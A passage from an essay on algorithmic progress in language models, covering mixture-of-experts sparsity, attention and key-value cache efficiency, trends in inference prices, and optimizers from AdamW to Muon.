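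Ling-mini-beta needs more memory than the dense model in this test because it has nearly three times as many weights to store. If a chip had room for only 6.1 billion weights, the mixture-of-experts model would have to shrink and would lose some of its advantage. Tian and colleagues report that a team led by Jan Ludziejewski found in 2025 that mixture-of-experts models can still beat dense ones under a limit on memory or total weights.

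Houyi Li and colleagues made the strictest comparison in 2025, in *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs under Strictly Equal Resources?* When two models have the same total number of weights, the mixture-of-experts model does less work per token, so it has to process more tokens, either new or repeated, to use the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues count this study as evidence for a gain of up to about 2×. Tian and colleagues found a gain of 7× when they let total weights differ, so much of that larger gain depends on having enough memory for the extra weights.

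The Ling-mini-beta test used the same amount of data for both models, but a mixture-of-experts model needs more data than a dense one to perform at its best. For a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOP, the fitted formulas give an optimum of about 180 billion tokens for a dense model and 323 billion for a mixture-of-experts model that runs 8% of its experts. A developer who is short of good text therefore can't get the full benefit of mixture of experts.

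The saving in **time** may also differ. Tian and colleagues count only arithmetic operations, and they acknowledge that the real saving can vary with hardware and implementation. If chips running the mixture-of-experts model spent a fifth of their time waiting for data to move between experts, and chips running the dense model never waited, a 7× saving in operations would be a 5.6× saving in time.

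The 7× figure is more relevant for a laboratory with plenty of memory, text and fast connections between chips, but part of that gain comes from buying those resources. A laboratory that only bought more memory to double its number of experts would therefore appear to have found a better algorithm.

### Each further step saves less

The formula also gives the value of making a model sparser. Each row of this table has twice as many experts as the row above, with the same compute per token and $G$ set to 12.

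| Share of experts that run | Gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP | Gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP | Improvement on the row above, at $10^{22}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6× | 3.6× | |
| 6.3% | 3.5× | 5.2× | 46% |
| 3.1% | 4.5× | 7.2× | 39% |
| 1.6% | 5.5× | 9.4× | 30% |
| 0.8% | 6.4× | 11.2× | 20% |

Every row doubles the memory needed for experts, and the saving in compute gets smaller each time. With unlimited experts, the gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP would level off at about 14×. Most of these figures are extrapolations, because Tian and colleagues ran their main experiments at up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and tested only one design at larger scale. Still, the shrinking benefit agrees with earlier work by Barret Zoph and colleagues, who concluded in 2022 that gains fall off sharply beyond 256 experts, although developers have since gone well past that number.

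Growth in compute partly makes up for the decline. For a model that runs 3.1% of its experts, the formula gives a gain that grows by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute, so mixture of experts may be another scale-dependent gain. This dependence on scale is less certain than the benefit of sparsity itself. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants of a scaling law, not its exponents. In those conditions the gain would stay about the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume such a constant gain, but they note that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might make it depend on scale.

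A newer idea, LatentMoE, is a further sign of small returns. It compresses each token's numbers before sending them to the routed experts, so the experts can be smaller and need less memory traffic. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), this reduced the loading of expert weights and the traffic between chips about fourfold. Nvidia used the saving to go from 128 experts with 6 active to 512 with 22 active, at roughly the same running cost.

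*LatentMoE* (2026) argues that activating more experts should improve a model because it allows far more combinations of them. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a direct test in a small model. The test halved the width at which the experts work and went from 8 active experts out of 128 to 16 out of 256, which raised the number of possible combinations from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{25}$. After 200 billion training tokens, average scores rose by only 0.21 points on text benchmarks and 0.37 on tests that combine text and images, gains so small that they could easily be chance. The benefit might be larger in bigger models, where memory traffic is a bigger constraint.

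### What the open models of 2026 report

DeepSeek-V3 ran 8 of its 256 routed experts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, ran 8 of 384. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that K2's developers used more experts because they had found that adding them kept lowering the loss at fixed compute. The models they tested all had eight active routed experts and one shared expert, and differed only in their total number of experts, according to a chart from the K2 report reproduced in Guo (2025). The table compares K2 with three models from 2026. The figures for A.X K2 come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

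| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Share of weights active | Routed experts that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 (2.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 (1.6%) |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 (3.1%) |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 (1.8%) |

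In the two sparsest models, the share of routed experts that run for each token has fallen by almost half since DeepSeek-V3. By the formula, halving it from 3.1% gives a gain of about 1.3×. But the active share of all weights has not fallen since Kimi K2, partly because attention and shared experts run for every token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the six routed experts that run for each token account for about half of the active weights, so halving their number would cut the active total by about a quarter.

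Moonshot AI reports in the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of K2. This figure combines the effects of new attention, new connections between layers, sparser experts, and better training and data. By the formula, reducing the share of active experts from 2.1% to 1.8% would save only about 6%. Greater sparsity alone was therefore probably a minor part of the 2.5× gain, though the formula doesn't cover LatentMoE, which K3 also uses.

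DeepSeek describes the changes to its expert layers between V3 and V4 as "minor adjustments". It changed the function that turns router outputs into scores. It also replaced the dense feed-forward steps in the first few layers with experts chosen by a fixed rule based on the token's identity, instead of by a learned router. In DeepSeek's own tests, the smaller V4-Flash beat the earlier V3.2 on most benchmarks before post-training, despite having fewer active weights. DeepSeek had also changed the data, attention and optimizer, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the expert layers.

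The gains from mixture of experts seem to be shrinking. Moving from a dense model to an early expert design gave a gain of about 2×, and moving to many small experts added roughly another 3.5×. The steps since 2025 seem to have added a few percent to 30% each. The evidence for these recent steps is weaker because it relies mostly on a formula fitted to much smaller models.

### Hardware sets the limit, and research moves it

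Adding more experts doesn't require a new idea, so falling gains from it would not be a clear sign of fishing-out. Developers have known how to do it since at least 2022, and the main obstacles are storing the experts and moving data between them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Its developer, Kimi (2026), recommends running it on 64 or more connected chips because it runs more efficiently when many chips can exchange data quickly.

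Much recent research on expert layers tries to loosen these limits. DeepSeek-V3 restricted how many machines could hold the experts for any one token, which reduced communication between machines. For V4, DeepSeek removed the restriction and redesigned how it divides the work between machines. It also wrote software that moves data while the chips are computing, so they spend less time waiting. K3's developers built a training system that keeps the load on every chip equal even when the router's choices are uneven. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* instead changes the layer's structure to avoid the imbalance.

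These improvements take research effort, but compute-equivalent gain does not count most of them because they save time rather than operations. A method that halves communication time may allow a developer to use twice as many experts, and the resulting 20% or 30% gain will look like a benefit of sparsity. Counting gains per researcher would therefore undervalue the engineering and overvalue the choice to add experts.

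Faster links and larger memory would probably let developers go further down the table of gains, but with the same diminishing returns. Developers can also build strong models without going that far. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion weights, of which 23 billion (6%) are active. At its release in November 2026, the model ranked first or second among open models on most of the agentic and coding benchmarks in its developers' comparison. Of the models compared, only MiniMax-M3 had fewer active weights.

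## Attention and cheaper inference, and whether they count

Mixture of experts reduces the computation in a transformer's feed-forward steps. Researchers have changed the attention steps at least as much, but most of the resulting savings come during inference, when a finished model generates text. Estimates based on training compute therefore leave them out. Some of the savings are large and recent, and researchers disagree about how much they should count as progress in AI software.

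### The two costs of attention

An attention step computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of them a list of $d$ numbers. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these lists for a whole text, the step computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing these scores by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps them moderate, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of the values. In a language model, this average includes only the values of the token itself and earlier tokens. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

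The first problem with long texts is the amount of arithmetic, since a text twice as long has four times as many query-key pairs. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 query heads of 128 numbers, so attention takes about 2.6 million operations per token for every earlier token. The weights take about 141 billion operations per token, however long the text is. After 8,000 tokens, attention adds 15% to the work. It matches the work for the weights at about 54,000 tokens, and at 128,000, the longest text the model accepts, it takes 2.4 times as much work as everything else.

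The second cost is memory. To generate a token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, so it keeps them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them each time. Llama 3.1 70B stores 8 sets of keys and values per layer, at two bytes per number. Each token therefore adds

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts keys and values and the last is the number of bytes. For 128,000 tokens the cache takes up 42 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, and the model's weights alone need 141.

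The cache also slows generation. For every new token, the chips have to read the weights and the whole cache from memory. A server handling many users at once can read the weights once for all of them, but it has to read each user's cache separately. With long texts, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a smaller cache makes generation faster even if the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

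### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Noam Shazeer proposed the simplest remedy, multi-query attention, in 2019. Every head keeps its own queries, but all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports his results on English-to-German translation. Training took about the same time per token (13.0 microseconds, down from 13.2), but the part of the model that writes the translation needed 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46, a 12-fold speedup. Translation quality did not fall, though prediction error rose by 1%.

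Larger models lost more quality this way, and developers mostly settled on a compromise called grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues introduced in 2023. It gives each group of heads its own keys and values. In their tests on a large translation and summarization model, ordinary attention scored 47.2 on average and took 1.51 seconds per example, while multi-query attention scored 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds. Grouped-query attention with eight groups scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds, nearly matching the quality of ordinary attention and the speed of multi-query attention.

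Llama 3.1 70B uses eight groups. The table shows how large its cache would be with the other two designs.

| Design | Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 64 | 2.6 MB | 336 GB |
| Grouped-query attention | 8 | 0.33 MB | 42 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 0.04 MB | 5 GB |

DeepSeek took a different approach in 2024 with multi-head latent attention. The model compresses a token's numbers $x$ into a short list $c$, stores only that, and derives every head's keys and values from it:

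$$c = xW_c, \qquad k = cW_k, \qquad v = cW_v$$

The model doesn't have to rebuild the keys. Because $q\cdot(cW_k)$ equals $(qW_k^{\top})\cdot c$, it can multiply the query by $W_k^{\top}$ once and compare the result directly with the stored lists. Rotary position embeddings would prevent this, because each key's rotation depends on its position. DeepSeek therefore applies them only to a small separate part of each query and key. Skarupke lists this detail among the many small changes of recent years.

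For each token, DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 compressed numbers and 64 for position in each of its 61 layers, a total of 70 kilobytes. With ordinary attention, its 128 heads would need about 4 megabytes, 57 times as much. But the compressed lists are longer than one head's keys and values, so each comparison takes roughly three times as many operations. The memory savings are worth the extra arithmetic when the chips would otherwise be idle until data arrives from memory.

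Reported savings often combine several changes. DeepSeek said that V2, the first model with this design, had a cache 93.3% smaller than that of its earlier 67-billion-weight model and could generate text 5.76 times as fast. Part of the cache reduction came from storing each number in about 6 bits instead of 16. Compression and fewer layers alone would have reduced the cache by 82%.

Byrnes describes this series as a recovery. Multi-query attention made long texts practical to process but lowered quality, and the later designs recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the cache small.

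### FlashAttention gives the same result with less memory traffic

FlashAttention (2022) leaves the attention formula unchanged and reorganizes how a chip computes it. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each head has 67 million attention scores. With 64 heads and two bytes per score, the scores take up 8.6 gigabytes per layer. Ordinary code writes these scores to the chip's large, slow memory and reads them back to apply the softmax.

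FlashAttention works through the keys in small blocks that fit into the chip's fast memory, and never stores the full table of scores. The difficulty is that softmax weights depend on all of the scores. For each query, the program therefore keeps the largest score so far, $m$, a running total of the weights, $z$, and a running weighted sum of the values, $o$. When a new block with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$ raises the maximum to $m'$, it rescales the old totals:

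$$z' = e^{m-m'}z + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last block, $o/z$ equals the output of the ordinary method, apart from rounding, so the model's quality doesn't suffer. But engineers have to write difficult code for each new kind of chip.

The attention calculation runs two to four times as fast as in a standard implementation. A whole training run speeds up less, because attention is only part of the work. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes for a model with about 50 million weights and from 484 to 320 minutes for one with 110 million, speedups of 1.3× and 1.5×. The compute-equivalent gain was about 1, because the number of training steps and the operations per step hardly changed.

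Other techniques speed up generation without changing the model. PagedAttention stores the cache in small blocks, so a server doesn't have to reserve memory for the longest possible answer. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than generating them one by one.

### Looking at fewer tokens

Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. The simplest form is a sliding window, which covers only the most recent tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS alternates between layers that use a sliding window and layers that attend to all earlier tokens. The cache in the windowed layers stops growing once the window is full, so for long texts the total cache is about half as large. Information from further back can reach a token only through the full-attention layers.

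In 2019, Rewon Child and colleagues at OpenAI designed a sparse attention pattern in which each token attends to a number of others that grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so total work grows as $n\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n^2$. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates the gain from sparse attention at 4.8× to 7×, which is probably too high. The lower figure comes from a model that matched the one it was compared with while using half the weights and 0.55 units of time per training step instead of 1.33. The paper multiplies these two savings, but this counts the same saving twice, because having fewer weights already shortens each step. The time saving alone gives 2.4×. The upper figure comes from a 2025 DeepSeek method that ran attention 9 times as fast in the forward pass and 6 times as fast in the backward pass. Those speedups apply to the attention calculation on long texts, not to the whole model.

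Sparse attention is also less useful for shorter texts. The same paper cites a 2025 finding by Piotr Nawrot and colleagues that, at around 32,000 tokens, using extra compute for denser attention is more efficient than using it for a larger model with sparser attention.

DeepSeek put a learned form of sparse attention into V3.2 in 2025. A small, fast scoring step rates all earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well as the previous version, and it cut its prices by more than half. But the scoring step still compares every pair of tokens, and the model has to keep the full cache because it might need any of it later. V4, from 2026, also shrinks the cache by merging the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. At one million tokens, DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro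 needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache, although it has more active weights.

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. It replaces the softmax weights with products of the form $f(q)\cdot f(k)$, where $f$ is a simple function. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output for token $t$ is then

$$\sum_{i \le t}\big(f(q_t)\cdot f(k_i)\big)\,v_i = f(q_t)^{\top}S_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + f(k_t)\,v_t^{\top}$$

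The table $S_t$ summarizes all earlier tokens and never grows. With 128-dimensional heads, it has 16,384 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Total computation rises only in proportion to the length of the text. But the model, like an LSTM, has to fit everything it has read into a fixed amount of memory, so it can lose an exact name or number from a hundred pages earlier.

Most developers who use linear attention therefore combine it with some full-attention layers. In Kimi Linear (2025), Moonshot AI used three linear layers for every full one. The company reported that, compared with a full-attention model trained in the same way, the cache was up to 75% smaller, generation was up to six times as fast at one million tokens, and scores were better. Alibaba adopted the same three-to-one ratio in Qwen3.5 in 2026. Skarupke had written in January 2026 that such methods "aren't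 really used yet", though he added that they might soon overtake the transformer.

The Chinese company MiniMax, by contrast, moved away from linear attention. Its MiniMax-01 model, released in January 2025, used it in seven of every eight layers, but M2, released that October, used full attention in every layer. MiniMax explained that its hybrid had matched full attention on common benchmarks, but that larger models turned out to be clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The supporting software was also less mature. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they replaced softmax with a sigmoid. Tests that use little compute can miss the weaknesses of a new kind of attention, so developers have to spend a lot of compute to find out whether it works.

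The memory savings from recent steps in this line of research are not obviously smaller than those from the early ones. Grouped-query attention cut Llama's cache 8-fold in 2023, and DeepSeek reports a 10-fold cut between V3.2 and V4, on top of the compression V3.2 already used. The 10-fold figure is for texts of a million tokens, and many uses involve far shorter ones. These savings are evidence against the idea that transformer research has produced only small gains since 2017. They are weak evidence about returns to effort, because nobody has published how many people and experiments each step took.

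### Why estimates based on training miss these gains

Researchers usually calculate training compute as $6ND$, which includes only operations that involve the weights and so omits the comparison of queries with keys. This omission hardly matters for short training texts, but a method that reduces the compute attention needs on long texts leaves the calculated total unchanged. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, a length at which more efficient attention saves almost no compute.

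A smaller cache doesn't help much in pretraining either. The model processes all the tokens of a training text together, so it doesn't have to reread a cache for each new token. A change that makes generation 12 times as fast can therefore have a compute-equivalent gain of 1 or slightly less. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, multi-query attention had a gain of 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger, and a sparse attention pattern had gains of 0.52 and 0.96.

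The two figures for the larger model are doubtful. Both versions finished with a lower loss than the plain model (3.535 and 3.418 against 3.542), and by the paper's definition, a version that does this within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1. The safest conclusion is that neither method harmed training much at 110 million weights.

Making attention more efficient during generation reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes many attempts at each problem. These attempts can take up much of the compute. Estimates of pretraining efficiency leave out these savings.

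Counting operations can also mislead researchers about hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of research summaries, includes a new index that rates chips for inference by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If researchers measure hardware progress in operations per dollar, some of the benefit of better memory will look like an improvement in software.

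### How fast inference is getting cheaper

Prices can be used to measure the combined effect of all these changes. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and uses the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), this decline is four times as fast as that for DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that for computing.

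For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the decline at roughly 725-fold. That is around 80-fold a year, much faster than the average decline.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part that comes from better software. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Then they fitted

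$$\ln(\text{price}) = b_0 + b_1\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b_2 t$$

where $s$ is the benchmark score and $t$ is time in years. The coefficient $b_2$ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. They kept only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. To reduce the influence of profit margins, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. Finally, they divided by the yearly improvement in hardware.

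| Measure | Yearly fall in price | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, five benchmarks, since 2023 | 13× | Hardware, margins and competition, and all software and data |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | 5.3× (science), 11.7× (mathematics) | The same, over a shorter period |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models | 4.6× (science), 4.7× (mathematics) | The same, with smaller margins |
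| Gundlach and colleagues, open models, net of hardware | 3.2× (science), 3.3× (mathematics) | Architecture, better data, distillation, post-training and serving software |

The widely quoted figure of 3× a year comes from the last row, and it is less certain than its frequent use suggests. The 90% intervals run from about 1.5× to 7× for science and from 1.4× to 8× for mathematics. The result also depends on which models are included. Across all 72 data points for open models on the science test, rather than the 35 for the best offers, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, and after the hardware correction it rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the best offers are the better guide to technical progress because many models are built for other goals, such as fast answers. That is reasonable, but it means the 3× describes how fast the best offers improved, not what a typical new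 open model achieved.

The hardware correction is also uncertain. They treated the cost of computing as falling by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. But the work they cite found that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and would give about 3.5×. They also compare their rate with a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency that Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured with hardware held fixed. That gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it suggests a lower rate of about 1.8× a year.

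Much of the gap between 3× and 13× has known causes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, combines the 3× with hardware improvements of about 1.5-fold a year and concludes that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least 4-fold a year. It attributes the faster fall in prices partly to price competition and to improvements in how companies serve their models. The periods also differ, since Roodman's data begin in 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast because the market was new.

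Models also now reach answers with shorter reasoning, which uses fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only 3-fold, because each token had become nearly three times as expensive.

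The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen, but the best models have not become cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. When they held price constant, about half of the progress over time remained on the science test, and most of it remained on mathematics and programming.

### What should count as progress?

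Tadepalli argues that inference efficiency is the kind of efficiency that matters for AI research done by AI, because it determines how many automated researchers the same chips can run. He compares its effect to population growth. Any method of saving inference compute counts, including multi-query attention, shorter reasoning and training a small model to imitate a large one. His estimate of efficiency progress gives half its weight to the 3.2× figure from open-model prices and a sixth each to three estimates based on training. The result is about 2.5× a year, which he uses to estimate the returns to research.

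In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts that inference has been getting about 3× cheaper a year but proposes that distillation is the main reason. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then pass scores that once required a large model. If this is right, the falling price mostly reflects improvements in the largest models and does not show that anyone has found a more efficient transformer.

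Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves by about 3× a year, and inference efficiency improves at about the same rate. Tadepalli sees the match as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree, while Byrnes thinks the similar numbers describe entirely different things. Byrnes has the better case, because much of the measured gain in training efficiency seems to come from the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs. That advantage cannot explain why one transformer became cheaper to run than another between 2024 and 2025.

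The evidence for distillation is indirect. In the price study, the price of models in the highest range of science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 in the lowest range. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation or mixture of experts could explain the difference. Distillation should have the largest effect on scores that, until recently, only the biggest models could reach. But prices for a new ability might also fall fast once the first provider faces competition, and nobody has measured how much of the 3× each cause contributes.

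Even if Byrnes is right about the cause, distillation still matters for Tadepalli's question, because a small model that can do the same research as a large one allows more copies to run. But developers also have to train the large model, and they often train the small one on far more text than the 2022 recipe suggests. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have to take that compute from other uses, so part of the historical fall in prices might not continue in a software intelligence explosion.

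Byrnes also objects that optimizations for particular hardware, among which he counts FlashAttention, lower precision and speculative decoding, have a limit. He points out that a chip can't be used beyond its full capacity and that a stored number can't have fewer than one bit. Developers who have gone from 16 bits to 4 have already used two of the four possible halvings.

This argument holds for FlashAttention, which performs the same calculation and can at best keep the chip fully occupied. It doesn't apply to compressed caches, sparse attention or linear layers, which reduce how much a model has to store or compute. These designs must have a limit too, since a model that stores nothing from a text can't answer questions about it. But a further 10-fold cut in V4 suggests that developers had not reached that limit by 2025.

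A developer who shrinks the cache 8-fold can serve up to eight times as many users with the same cache memory, or let each user work with texts eight times as long. The first choice lowers the price of reaching a given benchmark score. The second may leave both price and score unchanged on a benchmark of short questions, although the model can now read a whole code repository. Under Tadepalli's definitions, the first is a gain in efficiency, which means doing a task better or more cheaply, and the second is a gain in capability, which means doing a task that was previously impossible.

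Developers have often made the second choice. Meta did so with Llama 3.1, mostly through a better understanding of how to extend rotary embeddings, and Skarupke gives longer context as an example of small improvements adding up to a sudden gain in ability. If a task needs 100,000 tokens of input, a model limited to 8,192, as Llama 3 was, could not match a longer-context model with any amount of extra training compute, unless it could work through the text in pieces. The compute-equivalent gain is then undefined. Longer context may be the most valuable result of a decade of work on attention, but neither the training estimates nor the price trends include it.

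## Optimizers: Adam's long dominance and the search that resumed

A better optimizer cuts the training needed to reach a given loss, whereas most recent work on attention makes finished models cheaper to run. The compute-equivalent gain therefore measures an optimizer's benefit directly. For years, developers of large language models relied on the optimizer Adam and its close variant AdamW, while researchers proposed one replacement after another. In October 2024 an optimizer called Muon beat AdamW in a public training contest, and several developers of large open models have since adopted it. The breakdown of gains by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023, so it doesn't include Muon.

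### How Adam and AdamW change the weights

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program calculates a gradient for every weight. The gradient is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. SGD, the older rule, moves each weight against its gradient by an amount proportional to the gradient's size, so weights with small gradients barely move.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight. If $g_t$ is the weight's gradient at step $t$, they are

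$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The average $m$ smooths out differences between batches, and $v$ tracks how large the gradient usually is. Leaving out a small correction for the first few steps, AdamW then changes the weight $w$ by the rule

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,w_{t-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient is always 10 and one whose gradient is always 0.001 both move by about $\eta$ per step, because the division cancels the size. If a gradient keeps flipping between 10 and −10, $m$ stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

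The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Users of plain Adam added the decay to the gradient, so the division by $\sqrt{v}$ weakened it for weights with large gradients. In 2017, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter moved the decay outside the division, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result, AdamW, as the unchallenged default for nearly a decade.

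### Why the rivals did not last

AdamW remained dominant despite many claims of faster optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten such claims, eight of a 2× speedup, one of 1.4× and one of 3×.

Wen and colleagues found that many of these speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW baseline. Several papers used AdamW settings copied from GPT-3's recipe for a model of about 100 million weights. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore appear to double the speed of training if its inventors tuned it carefully but left AdamW at the copied learning rate.

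Using identical settings for both optimizers doesn't solve the problem. Lion, one of the rivals, does best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW does best with about 0.1. Stopping early can also mislead, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once as developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run.

The Sophia paper claimed a 2× speedup over AdamW. Its comparison used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but the training code did not fully shuffle the text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Sophia had no significant advantage in models with fewer than 500 million weights.

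This was already known before 2025. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared the optimizers of their time across a range of tasks. Wen and colleagues summarize the results as showing that the best optimizer depended on the task and that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups.

### Muon, step by step

Adam treats each weight as a separate number. But most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices, and Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced, updates a whole matrix at once. If $G_t$ is the matrix of gradients for a weight matrix $W$, the program goes through four steps:

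1. It adds the new gradients to a decaying sum of earlier ones, the momentum: $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$.
2. It divides $M_t$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives a matrix $X_0$ of standard size.
3. It repeats the following calculation, a Newton–Schulz iteration, five times:

$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + b\,(X_kX_k^{\top})X_k + c\,(X_kX_k^{\top})^2X_k$$

4. It subtracts the result, multiplied by the learning rate, from the weights: $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta X_5$.

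The iteration makes the update about equally strong in every direction. Any matrix can be written as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ describe perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which are the matrix's strengths in those directions. In a typical update, a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Orthogonalization sets all the strengths to 1, leaving $UV^{\top}$.

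Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly is slow on modern chips, but the iteration needs only matrix multiplications. Each pass leaves the directions unchanged and turns every singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. With the standard constants of 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and then 0.71 over five passes. One of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference between them almost disappears. Neither result is exactly 1, but Muon works well with this rough approximation.

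Muon trains only the attention and feed-forward matrices. AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output layer, the normalization weights and other small parts.

The extra arithmetic depends mainly on the batch size. For a square matrix of width $n$, one pass takes three multiplications of $2n^3$ operations each, so five passes take $30n^3$. Ordinary training takes about $6n^2$ operations per token for the same matrix. With $B$ tokens in a batch, the overhead is therefore

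$$\frac{30n^3}{6n^2B} = \frac{5n}{B}$$

This is less than 0.1% at a width of 4,096 and 25 million tokens per batch, but 47% at a width of 384 and 4,096 tokens per batch.

Muon is related to an older optimizer, Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta and colleagues published in 2018. Shampoo keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^{\top}$ and $R$ of $G^{\top}G$, which record how the gradients in different rows and columns vary together, and uses the update $L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$. Khona, Vavre and colleagues point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) that without the averaging, this update is exactly $UV^{\top}$, which Muon approximates. SOAP, a later variant of Shampoo, uses the same averages to rotate the gradient, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. Shampoo and SOAP need much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less than AdamW because it stores one running quantity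 per weight instead of two.

### From a contest to trillion-weight models

Muon's first success was in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024, a speedup of 1.26×. This is better evidence than most optimizer papers offer, because earlier contestants had a strong incentive to tune AdamW well and the measured time includes Muon's extra arithmetic.

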